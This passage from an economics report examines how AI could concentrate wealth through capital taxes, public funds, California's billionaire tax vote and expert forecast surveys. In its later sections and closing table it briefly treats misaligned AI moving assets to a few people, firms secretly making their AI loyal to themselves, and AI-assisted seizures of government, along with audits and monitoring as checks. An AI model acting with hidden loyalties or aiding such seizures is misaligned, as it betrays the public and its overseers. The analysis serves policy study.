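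Antitrust law can also weaken the people who sell to AI companies by keeping them from bargaining together. *Collective Bargaining in the Information Economy Can Address AI-Driven Power Concentration* (Vincent, Prewitt and Li, 2025) calls on governments to clarify when journalists, researchers and artists may jointly negotiate over the use of their work. If 100 newspapers cover the same events, a developer can do without any one of them and will pay each very little. If they negotiated together, they could demand much more, because the developer needs at least some of them. Part of the money would go to the newspapers' owners, though, and small developers might struggle to pay.

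### A public fund that owns a fifth of capital

Return to the economy where capital receives 70% of income and the top 1% get 10% of wages and 45% of capital income, which gives them 34.5% of all income. Suppose every company now issues new shares to a public fund until the fund owns 20% of all capital, and the fund pays everyone an equal dividend. The top 1% then receive

0.8 × 45% + 0.2 × 1% = 36.2% of capital income,

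and their share of all income falls to 28.3% (3% from work and 25.3% from capital). To bring it down to 24%, where it stood when capital received 40% of income, the fund would need to own about 34% of capital.

If national income were $25 trillion and the population 340 million, the fund would receive $3.5 trillion a year, or about $10,300 per person. If it paid all of this out, its share of capital would shrink. If capital earns 5% and private owners reinvest four-fifths of that, their capital grows by 4% a year, and the fund's share would fall from 20% to 10% in 20 years. To keep its 20%, the fund would also have to reinvest four-fifths of its earnings, which would cut the first year's dividend to about $2,100 per person. A 20% tax on capital income avoids this problem because it takes a fifth of whatever capital earns.

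How the fund gets its shares also matters. Buying a fifth of the $64.5 trillion in stocks and mutual funds that American households own would cost about $13 trillion. If the government borrowed that money, the sellers would hold cash or bonds instead of shares and be no poorer. The public would gain only what the shares earned above the interest on the debt. Growiec and colleagues describe a proposal by M. B. Garman that would instead require large firms to hand over part of their stock-market value. Basing each firm's contribution on its domestic sales would give firms less reason to move abroad.

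A fund also depends on the law to protect it. Alaska has paid residents a yearly dividend from its oil fund since 1982, but in 2016 the governor halved the dividend to $1,022 to save money. And a fund with 20% of every large company would be the biggest shareholder in many of them, so whoever appointed its managers would gain a lot of economic power. Citizens could elect the managers, or the fund could give up its voting rights.

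Official statistics might not count claims on the fund. If they didn't, and everyone's private holdings shrank by a fifth, the top 1%'s measured share of wealth would stay the same.

### Who pays a tax on capital

Trammell and Patel argue that under full automation, a progressive global tax on capital would be essentially the only way to keep inequality from becoming extreme. They want it to be global because capital would move more easily than it does today. Suppose an investor has equal amounts in two countries, and one of them raises its tax. If she puts all new investment in the other country, that country will have twice as much of her capital as the first after about a decade if her return is 5%, but within a year if it is 100%. Capital would also be easier to move because robot factories would not need a skilled local workforce. A tax haven could outgrow the countries that were trying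 to punish it.

Albrecht replies that taxing capital hurts workers as long as labour matters. He argues that savers insist on a minimum return, so they respond to a tax by investing less until the return before tax rises enough to offset it. Workers then have less equipment and earn lower wages. A global tax would stop capital from moving to another country, but it couldn't stop people from saving less.

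We can test his argument with the earlier example, where s, the elasticity of substitution, is 2. Capital starts with a 12% return and loses 5% of its value a year, and savers want 3% for waiting. Output starts at $100, of which workers receive $60. We then add a 40% tax on the return after depreciation and give all the revenue to workers.

| Once capital has adjusted | Wages | Payments to workers | Owners' income after tax and depreciation |
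|---|---|---|---|
| No tax | $90 | $0 | $51 |
| 40% tax, savers insist on 3% after tax | $69 | $13 | $19 |
| 40% tax, owners invest as much as before | $90 | $20 | $30 |

In the second row, workers end up with $82 instead of $90, even though they receive all the tax revenue. This supports Albrecht. But owners' income falls by more than half, so the tax still reduces concentration. A government might accept the workers' loss if it cared more about limiting the power of the very rich than about wages. In the third row, workers gain $20.

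The outcome therefore depends on how strongly saving responds to returns. Albrecht uses the second row's assumption as a benchmark but acknowledges it could be wrong. Trammell and Patel favour taxing large inheritances, which should reduce saving by less than a yearly tax would because so many bequests are unplanned.

The dispute is also partly about timing. When wages are only 3% of national income, a 25% fall in wages costs workers less than 1% of national income, and a capital tax could easily fund larger payments to them. Until then, a consumption tax could be an alternative because it doesn't discourage saving. Growiec and colleagues cite research that gives it a leading role during the transition, but it might fail later if AI systems used much of the economy's output. Trammell and Patel add that a flat consumption tax wouldn't stop capital from becoming concentrated, because someone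 who never spent his fortune would pay almost nothing and could still use it to control companies.

### California's billionaire tax

In November 2026, Californians voted on Proposition 40, a one-time 5% tax on residents worth more than $1 billion. WFTV's *A California billionaire tax proposal faced a major setback* reports that 52% rejected it. Voters also narrowly approved Proposition 42, which bans future state taxes on financial assets. Only another popular vote can undo that ban. The election therefore made the state's distribution of wealth harder to change.

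About 80 donors gave more than $333 million to the campaign against the tax, according to Ynetnews' *The ‘Avengers’ won*, and opponents outspent supporters by ten to one. Google's co-founder Sergey Brin gave $102 million. Around two dozen members of the group or their representatives held weekly calls to press one another to give more. Olson expected small groups to coordinate in this way. Even if the tax had raised only $30 billion, lowering its chance of passing by just over one percentage point would have made the campaign worth its cost to the donors and other billionaires as a group.

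Money was only one reason the tax failed. California's Democratic governor, Gavin Newsom, opposed it, as did the state's medical association and one of its teachers' unions. Many feared that billionaires would leave. According to a Stanford University study described by CBS News, those who had already left had taken about $540 billion with them, or 30% of the wealth of California's billionaires. The study's revenue estimate for the tax was about $30 billion, while supporters had promised $100 billion. Departures explain only part of that gap, since 5% of the remaining $1.26 trillion would be $63 billion.

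Taxes on high incomes did better. Voters in Washington upheld a 9.9% tax on household income above $1 million, and voters in Colorado approved higher rates for high earners. Campaigns in both states spent far less than those in California, so money may explain why the California tax lost, but voters may also prefer taxing income to taxing assets.

Even if it had raised $100 billion, Proposition 40 would have lowered the American top 1%'s share of wealth by at most about 0.05 percentage points. *California voters reject one-time wealth tax on billionaires* reports that Newsom has proposed a national tax on billionaires instead. Brin moved to Nevada before the date that determined who would owe the California tax. A national tax would be harder to escape because the United States taxes its citizens wherever they live.

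To stop wealth from becoming more concentrated, a national tax would have to apply every year and cover more than just billionaires. A yearly tax of roughly 1.4% on all the wealth of the top 1% would have cancelled out its faster growth since 1990 if nobody had avoided the tax. At the pace of the past two years, the rate would have to be about 4.5%.

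## Combining the pathways and ranking their links

A yearly wealth tax would slow the growth of large fortunes, relief payments would prevent forced sales, and audits could expose secret loyalties. Each policy weakens a different link between AI and concentrated economic power. No government has the money and votes to pursue them all at once, so it helps to know which link is strongest. But "strongest" can mean at least four things, and which link ranks first depends on the meaning used.

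### Four meanings of "strongest"

Fraud and collusion are the most probable links, because criminals and some landlords already enrich themselves this way. A seizure of government would have the largest effect if it happened, since it could add over 30 percentage points to the top 1%'s share of wealth, far more than any fraud.

The best-evidenced link is the one whose strength researchers have measured most reliably. This may be the crash of 2008, after which surveys of household finances recorded a rise in the top tenth's share. The most changeable link is the one that a feasible policy could weaken most. The relief payments of 2020 suggest that forced sales may be that link.

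These meanings suit different decisions. A research funder should look for links with large effects but poor evidence, because a new finding there could change the overall estimate most. A legislator should care more about changeability, since even a probable and well-documented link is a poor target if no law can weaken it.

### Why the product can't rank the links

The chance that a whole pathway happens is the product of the chances of its links. In the earlier example of a seizure of government, the four invented chances multiply to 0.6%. Halving any one of them gives 0.3%, so all four links are equally strong on this test.

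| Link | Chance | Pathway if the chance halves | Pathway if it rises by 10 points | Pathway if it becomes certain |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Someone tries | 10% | 0.3% | 1.2% | 6% |
| The attempt succeeds | 20% | 0.3% | 0.9% | 3% |
| The winners take half of all wealth | 50% | 0.3% | 0.72% | 1.2% |
| They keep it for three years | 60% | 0.3% | 0.7% | 1% |

The links differ in how far their probabilities could realistically move. If AI is making every step easier, the least probable link deserves the closest watch because it has the most room to rise. Policies to reduce the danger should be judged by how much they can lower the pathway's overall probability. If new laws cut attempts by a fifth, that probability falls from 0.6% to 0.48%. If audits and human command of the army cut the success rate from 20% to 5%, it falls to 0.15%.

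Poor evidence matters in a similar way. Suppose the chance of an attempt could be anything from 2% to 50%, while the chance of keeping the wealth is surely between 50% and 70%. The pathway's probability could then range from 0.12% to 3% because of the uncertainty about attempts, but only from 0.5% to 0.7% because of the uncertainty about keeping the wealth. Research on attempts would therefore be much more useful.

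Multiplying the probabilities also goes wrong if an analyst estimates each link without assuming that the earlier links have held. Suppose AI has a 30% chance of replacing most office work, and capital's share of income, considered on its own, has a 30% chance of passing 60%. Multiplying these gives a 9% chance of both. But if AI did replace most office work, the chance of such a high capital share might be 80%, which would make the combined chance 24%.

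### What economists and others forecast

From October 2025 to February 2026, Karger and colleagues asked people to forecast several of these links. The final sample had 69 economists, 27 employees of AI companies, 25 AI policy researchers, 38 "superforecasters" (people with a record of unusually accurate predictions) and 401 members of the public. Answering took eight hours on average, and the experts earned $100 an hour.

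Respondents considered three scenarios for which tasks AI will be able to do by the end of 2030 as cheaply and reliably as people do them today.

| Scenario | Programming | Robots | Average economist's probability |
|---|---|---|---|
| Slow | AI can do half of the freelance jobs that take an experienced person a day | They can unload dishwashers in some homes | 38.6% |
| Moderate | AI can do almost all freelance jobs that take five days | They wash dishes as fast as people do | 47.4% |
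| Rapid | AI surpasses all freelance programmers | They can help in any home or factory | 14.0% |

In the rapid scenario, AI also compresses years of research into months or days. The median economist gave this scenario a 10% chance, and the middle half gave it between 7% and 20%.

The survey measured inequality as the share of American household wealth that the richest tenth own, which was 71.2% in 2023. (The Federal Reserve's figure, from different data, was 68.9% in mid-2026.) The table shows each group's median forecast. The last column uses the low and high figures respondents gave for rapid progress. A typical respondent saw a one in ten chance of a result below the low figure and the same chance of a result above the high one.

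| Group | 2030 | 2050 | 2050 with rapid progress | Range for 2050 with rapid progress |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Economists | 73.2% | 75% | 80% | 70–85% |
| AI experts | 72.9% | 75% | 80% | 70–90% |
| Superforecasters | 72.1% | 74.5% | 75% | 65–85% |
| General public | 72% | 75% | 80% | 73–85% |

Economists expect rapid AI progress to return wealth in the United States to an earlier level of concentration. The top tenth last held 80% of it in 1939, according to Karger and colleagues' summary. The economists also expect the typical household to get richer. Their median forecast for household income in 2050 with rapid progress is $100,000 after inflation, compared with $80,610 in 2023.

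Economists' most common reason for expecting more inequality was the shift of income from workers to owners. They expected the labour share to fall from 55.5% in 2025 to 50% in 2050, or to 45% with rapid progress. If ownership stayed as unequal as in the earlier illustration, the 10.5-point fall under rapid progress would raise the top 1%'s share of all income by about 3.7 points. Their second most common theme was redistribution and tax policy. One economist found it hard to imagine that voters in a functioning democracy wouldn't demand redistribution if far fewer people worked. This may be why the low end of the economists' range is slightly below today's level.

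Superforecasters thought rapid progress would add only half a point by 2050. They were more likely than the other groups to stress how unpredictable politics and society could become by then.

### Where the uncertainty lies

Karger and colleagues also broke down the economists' uncertainty about the top tenth's share in 2050. About 79% of it was each economist's own uncertainty about what would happen in a given scenario, and 19% was disagreement between economists about the same thing. Only 2% came from uncertainty about whether progress would be rapid, so knowing the scenario in advance would barely reduce the economists' uncertainty.

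That 2% is low partly because they considered rapid progress unlikely, but it would only about double if rapid progress had a 50% chance. On this evidence, we know least about the later links, such as who owns the capital and how governments respond.

The survey has several weaknesses. Karger and colleagues contacted 4,866 experts, but only 147 (3%) completed it, and the researchers then excluded some of those. The economists who took part were younger and more often European than those invited, and only two came from a list of especially well-known economists. Weighting the answers to correct for experience and location changed little. The survey also displayed historical data prominently, which may have pulled forecasts towards the past.

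Respondents could also interpret the same label differently. Two economists might both imagine rapid progress, but one might picture excellent software and clumsy robots while the other pictures excellent software and excellent robots. Some apparent disagreement about economics could therefore be disagreement about what AI will be able to do.

The scenarios also stop in 2030, while the wealth forecasts run to 2050. AI that matched the rapid description in 2035 would still have 15 years to change who owns what, so 14% probably understates the chance that such AI arrives in time to matter. The survey closed before Anthropic announced Claude Mythos Preview. A separate panel answered a shorter version in February and early March 2026, and its median economist gave rapid progress a 20% chance, twice the main survey's figure. The panels contained different people, so the higher figure doesn't prove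 that opinions had shifted. Their forecasts of economic outcomes hardly differed.

### What rapid progress adds to the chance of a severe rise

If rapid progress makes a severe rise (the top 1% holding at least half of household wealth) more likely, it adds

chance of rapid progress × (chance of a severe rise with it − chance without it).

Assume that a severe rise has a 50% chance with rapid progress and a 20% chance without it. The link's strength is the difference, 30 percentage points. Economists put the chance of rapid progress at only 14%, so the link adds 0.14 × 30 = 4.2 points to the overall chance of a severe rise. If the chance of rapid progress were 50%, the link would add 15 points.

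The forecasts roughly support probabilities of 50% and 20% for a different event, in which the top tenth hold 80%. With rapid progress, the median forecast is 80%, which implies about a 50% chance of reaching that share. Without rapid progress, the economists' forecasts centre on 74% or 75%, with a standard deviation of about 6 points. Assuming a bell curve with that spread, the chance of 80% or more is between 17% and 21%.

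How this relates to the top 1% depends on who loses wealth. The top 1% now own about 47% of the top tenth's wealth. If that proportion stayed the same and the top tenth held 80% of all wealth, the top 1% would hold about 38%, which is barely a moderate rise. But if everyone else, including the next 9%, lost the same proportion of their wealth to the top 1%, the top 1% would hold half of all wealth when the top tenth held only 77%. We therefore can't use the survey to estimate how likely a severe rise is. The last column below shows the same calculation with much lower assumed chances.

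| Chance of rapid progress | Added if a severe rise has a 50% chance with it and 20% without | Added if the chances are 10% and 2% |
|---|---|---|
| 10% (median economist) | 3.0 points | 0.8 points |
| 14% (average economist) | 4.2 points | 1.1 points |
| 20% (median economist in the later panel) | 6.0 points | 1.6 points |
| 50% (assumption) | 15.0 points | 4.0 points |

### Causes that strengthen each other

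A family that sells its shares in a crash loses more if AI is about to make those shares far more profitable. The combined effect of capability and turbulence could therefore exceed the sum of their separate effects. Suppose the chances of a severe rise are as follows:

| | No turbulence | Turbulence |
|---|---|---|
| Without highly capable AI | 5% | 7% |
| With highly capable AI | 25% | 40% |

With neither cause present, the table has 5%. Capability alone adds 20 points and turbulence alone adds 2, so both together would give 27% if their effects added up. The table has 40%, and the extra 13 points appear only when both causes are present. How much of the increase we attribute to each cause therefore depends on which we add first. If capability comes first, it adds 20 points and turbulence then adds 15. If turbulence comes first, it adds 2 points and capability then adds 33. Averaged over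 both orders, capability adds 26.5 points and turbulence adds 8.5, for the full increase of 35. Economists call this average the Shapley value.

This average is a fair way to divide up an effect, but a government deciding whether to prevent turbulence needs to know how much prevention would lower the chance of a severe rise. Prevention lowers it by 2 percentage points without highly capable AI and by 15 points with it. The expected reduction is therefore 3.8 points if such AI has a 14% chance of arriving, and 13.7 points if it has a 90% chance.

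Causes can also weaken each other, so not every cause on the list adds to the danger. Visible misalignment slows the adoption of AI and makes AI a worse tool for a plotter. Suppose misalignment alone leaves the chance of a severe rise at 5%, but lowers it from 25% to 22% when AI is highly capable. Averaged over the two orders in which these causes can be added, misalignment lowers the chance by 1.5 percentage points.

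### Counting the same effect twice

Highly capable AI also causes some of the turbulence, for example by replacing workers quickly. Suppose the chance of turbulence is 10% without such AI and 40% with it. Based on the table above, the chance of a severe rise is then 5.2% without such AI and 31% with it, so the AI adds 25.8 percentage points. The extra turbulence accounts for 4.5 of those points.

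An analyst might then estimate turbulence separately. With highly capable AI, a 40% chance of turbulence times its 15-point effect gives 6 points. Adding these 6 points to 25.8 would count the 4.5 points twice, because the 25.8 already includes them.

Misuse raises the same problem. In the earlier seizure example, AI added 1.2 percentage points to the chance of a severe rise. That increase depends on both a capable AI system and a person willing to misuse it, so the total should include it only once.

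The safest method is to list futures that can't overlap, estimate the probability of each, and add up the probabilities. With a 14% chance of highly capable AI, the same assumptions give the following result.

| Future | Its chance | Chance of a severe rise in it | Contribution |
|---|---|---|---|
| Neither cause | 77.4% | 5% | 3.9 points |
| Turbulence only | 8.6% | 7% | 0.6 points |
| Highly capable AI only | 8.4% | 25% | 2.1 points |
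| Both | 5.6% | 40% | 2.2 points |
| Total | 100% | | 8.8% |

The two futures with highly capable AI make up 14% of the probability but almost half of the total. A table covering all four causes would have 16 futures, and nobody has good enough evidence to fill in the numbers for most of them. Using a smaller table with rough ranges is more honest than inventing precise numbers to fill a larger one.

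Pathways can also overlap because people give one mechanism two names. A reader commenting on *New 80k problem profile*, Rose Hadshar's forum post introducing her profile for 80,000 Hours, argues that the most important economic route is missing. The reader's argument is that copies of one AI system could coordinate far better than people can, so size would no longer hold back a huge organisation. Hadshar doubts that this would make very large organisations unbeatable, since they might innovate less and all their copies could fail in the same way. She adds that if many countries had similar AI, they could all reorganise like this and none would dominate. These economies of scale would therefore concentrate power only if there were a large gap in AI capability, so an analyst who has already estimated that gap shouldn't add them as a separate pathway.

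### A survey of AI risk specialists

*Prioritization of Risks from Artificial Intelligence* (Saeri, Graham and colleagues, 2026) reports a survey of 272 specialists about 24 risks from AI. It used the Delphi method, in which experts answer anonymously, read one another's reasons and may then revise their answers. The three rounds ran from September to November 2025, and 214 people completed all of them.

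The experts estimated the chance that each risk would cause a catastrophe within five years. They gave one estimate assuming no additional precautions and another assuming that governments and companies take pragmatic, cost-effective ones.

| Risk | No additional precautions | Pragmatic precautions |
|---|---|---|
| Dangerous capabilities | 21.5% | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 21% | 12% |
| Power centralization | 18% | 11% |
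| Misalignment | about 17% | 9% |
| Competitive dynamics (a race between developers or states) | 16.6% | 7% |

These figures are much more alarming than the economists' forecasts, but the two surveys asked about different things. In the survey behind these figures, a catastrophe could mean more than a million deaths, more than $100 billion in financial losses, or harm such as the global collapse of democracy. A loss of $100 billion is about 0.05% of American household wealth, while a moderate rise in concentration would shift about $9 trillion to the top 1%. The 18% for power centralization is therefore not an estimate of the chance of a severe rise in concentration.

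We can't add the risks together either. The definition of power centralization includes an unfair distribution of benefits, which overlaps with the category "inequality and unemployment". Saeri and colleagues did not ask how likely it was that at least one catastrophe would happen, and they warn that the catastrophes are probably correlated.

The survey is most useful for its hints about how much each risk could be reduced. The estimated chance of catastrophe was 58% lower with precautions for competitive dynamics, but only 39% lower for power centralization. One participant called power centralization perhaps the most "stubbornly persistent" risk, because the companies that build AI are often best placed to profit from it. But Saeri and colleagues described the precautions vaguely, so each expert may have imagined different ones. They also didn't ask how easy each risk would be to reduce.

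Another reason for caution is that the experts were specialists in AI risk who chose which of the 24 topics to rate, and people tend to specialise in dangers that worry them. Forecasting research has often found that such specialists give extreme outcomes much higher chances than superforecasters do. The 95% confidence interval for power centralization, 12% to 25%, reflects only how much the answers varied and doesn't correct for any shared bias.

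### Disagreement about what to rank

The ranking of the links also depends on which outcome one fears. Hadshar writes that some people worry only about one person or a small group gaining total control, while others also worry about hundreds or thousands of people with unchecked power. Seizures of power matter most if the worry is total control, because economic growth alone would rarely leave one person in charge. For people with the broader worry, the steady transfer of income to shareholders may matter more.

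People who fear a deliberate seizure of power also disagree about whether the head of an AI company or a head of state would attempt it. The answer affects which precautions make sense, since a government audit could reveal that a company had secretly made its AI loyal to itself but would offer little protection against the government.

Hadshar says that nobody yet understands the relative importance of power grabs, gradual disempowerment and the "intelligence curse", in which governments neglect people whose work they no longer need. Policies often address only one of these, but she suggests that transparency about who uses which AI capabilities, and with how much computing power, might help with all three. One commenter doubts there is any danger, arguing that people soon run out of things to want for themselves and would be generous with the rest of a vast fortune. Even if that is true,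 everyone else would still depend on what the very rich chose to give.

### Grading the links

The table at the end gives rough judgements of ten links over the next 20 years. A probability is high if the link is more likely than not to hold, and low if the chance is below 10%. Assuming the rest of the pathway holds, an effect is small if it would add less than one percentage point to the top 1%'s share of wealth, and large if it would add more than five. Evidence is good if it comes mainly from measurements of real economies, fair if it comes from experiments, models or a short record, and poor if it is mostly argument.

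The changeability grades assume that a government wants to act. Whether wealthy opponents would stop it is a separate link in the last row, so that this one obstacle doesn't lower several grades.

The link from a higher capital share to larger fortunes for those who already own most capital is the only one with a favourable grade in all four columns. The obstacle to acting on it is political, as the defeat of California's billionaire tax showed. Seizure of government would have a very large effect, but its probability is low and the evidence for it is poor. Its place in any overall ranking depends almost entirely on that probability, which nobody can measure.

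| Link | Probability | Effect | Evidence | Changeability | What would change the grades |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| AI takes over work → income moves from wages to owners | High: economists expect it even without rapid progress | Medium, or large with full automation | Fair: mostly models and earlier machines | Low: firms adopt whatever is cheaper | A steady labour share despite wide automation would lower the probability. Data from firms that need almost no staff would improve the evidence. |
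| Higher capital share → the richest own more | High: the top 1% own half of all shares | Large: reinvested returns compound | Good on ownership, fair on future returns | High: taxes or a public fund could offset it | Wide ownership of AI companies would reduce the probability and effect. Easier movement of capital abroad would reduce changeability. |
| Technical lead → lasting profits for one firm | Medium: revenue is concentrated, but rivals follow within months | Medium: a few founders and investors gain | Fair: only a few years of data | Medium: competition law works slowly | A lead of over a year, or clear proof that AI speeds up its own development, would raise the probability. |
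| Faster growth → one country produces over half of world output | Low: other countries copy and trade | Extreme for other countries, unclear for the top 1% | Poor: models and loose historical parallels | Medium: sharing technology would slow it | Several years of self-reproducing robot factories in only one country would raise the probability and improve the evidence. |
| Misaligned AI → wealth moves to a few people | Low: visible failures slow adoption | Small, and possibly negative | Poor: researchers have measured only slight biases | Medium: monitoring helps but favours large firms | AI systems caught holding assets for months would raise the probability. Cheap monitoring would raise changeability. |
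| Fraud and collusion → perpetrators and shareholders gain | High: both already happen | Small: under one point in 20 years | Fair: good simulations, few market studies | High: courts can stop firms from pooling data | Proof that software raises prices by 5% on more than half of spending would make the effect medium. |
| AI-assisted seizure of government → rulers take assets | Low: several unlikely steps must all succeed | Large: possibly more than 30 points | Poor: arguments and old coups | Medium: audits help until leaders remove them | An army or civil service run mostly by AI under one person's control would raise the probability. A proven secret loyalty would improve the evidence. |
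| Restricted access → lasting advantage for chosen firms | Low: most restrictions of 2026 ended within weeks, except for hacking | Small: at most a few hundredths of a point | Fair: one year of experience | High: deadlines and better vetting | Permanent restrictions, or proof that partners kept the customers they won, would raise the probability and effect. |
| Job losses and crashes → forced sales to the rich | Medium: it depends on savings and support | Medium: one or two points, more if house prices fall | Good: records from 2008 and 2020 | High: relief payments can prevent sales | Permanent job losses without lasting support would raise the probability. A crash confined to shares could reduce the effect. |
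| Concentrated wealth → laws that protect it | Medium: money blocks some reforms, but the industry also loses votes | Large: it can preserve the gains from every other link | Fair: studies of political influence disagree | Low: those who benefit can resist reform | A national wealth tax that survived several elections would lower the probability and raise changeability. |
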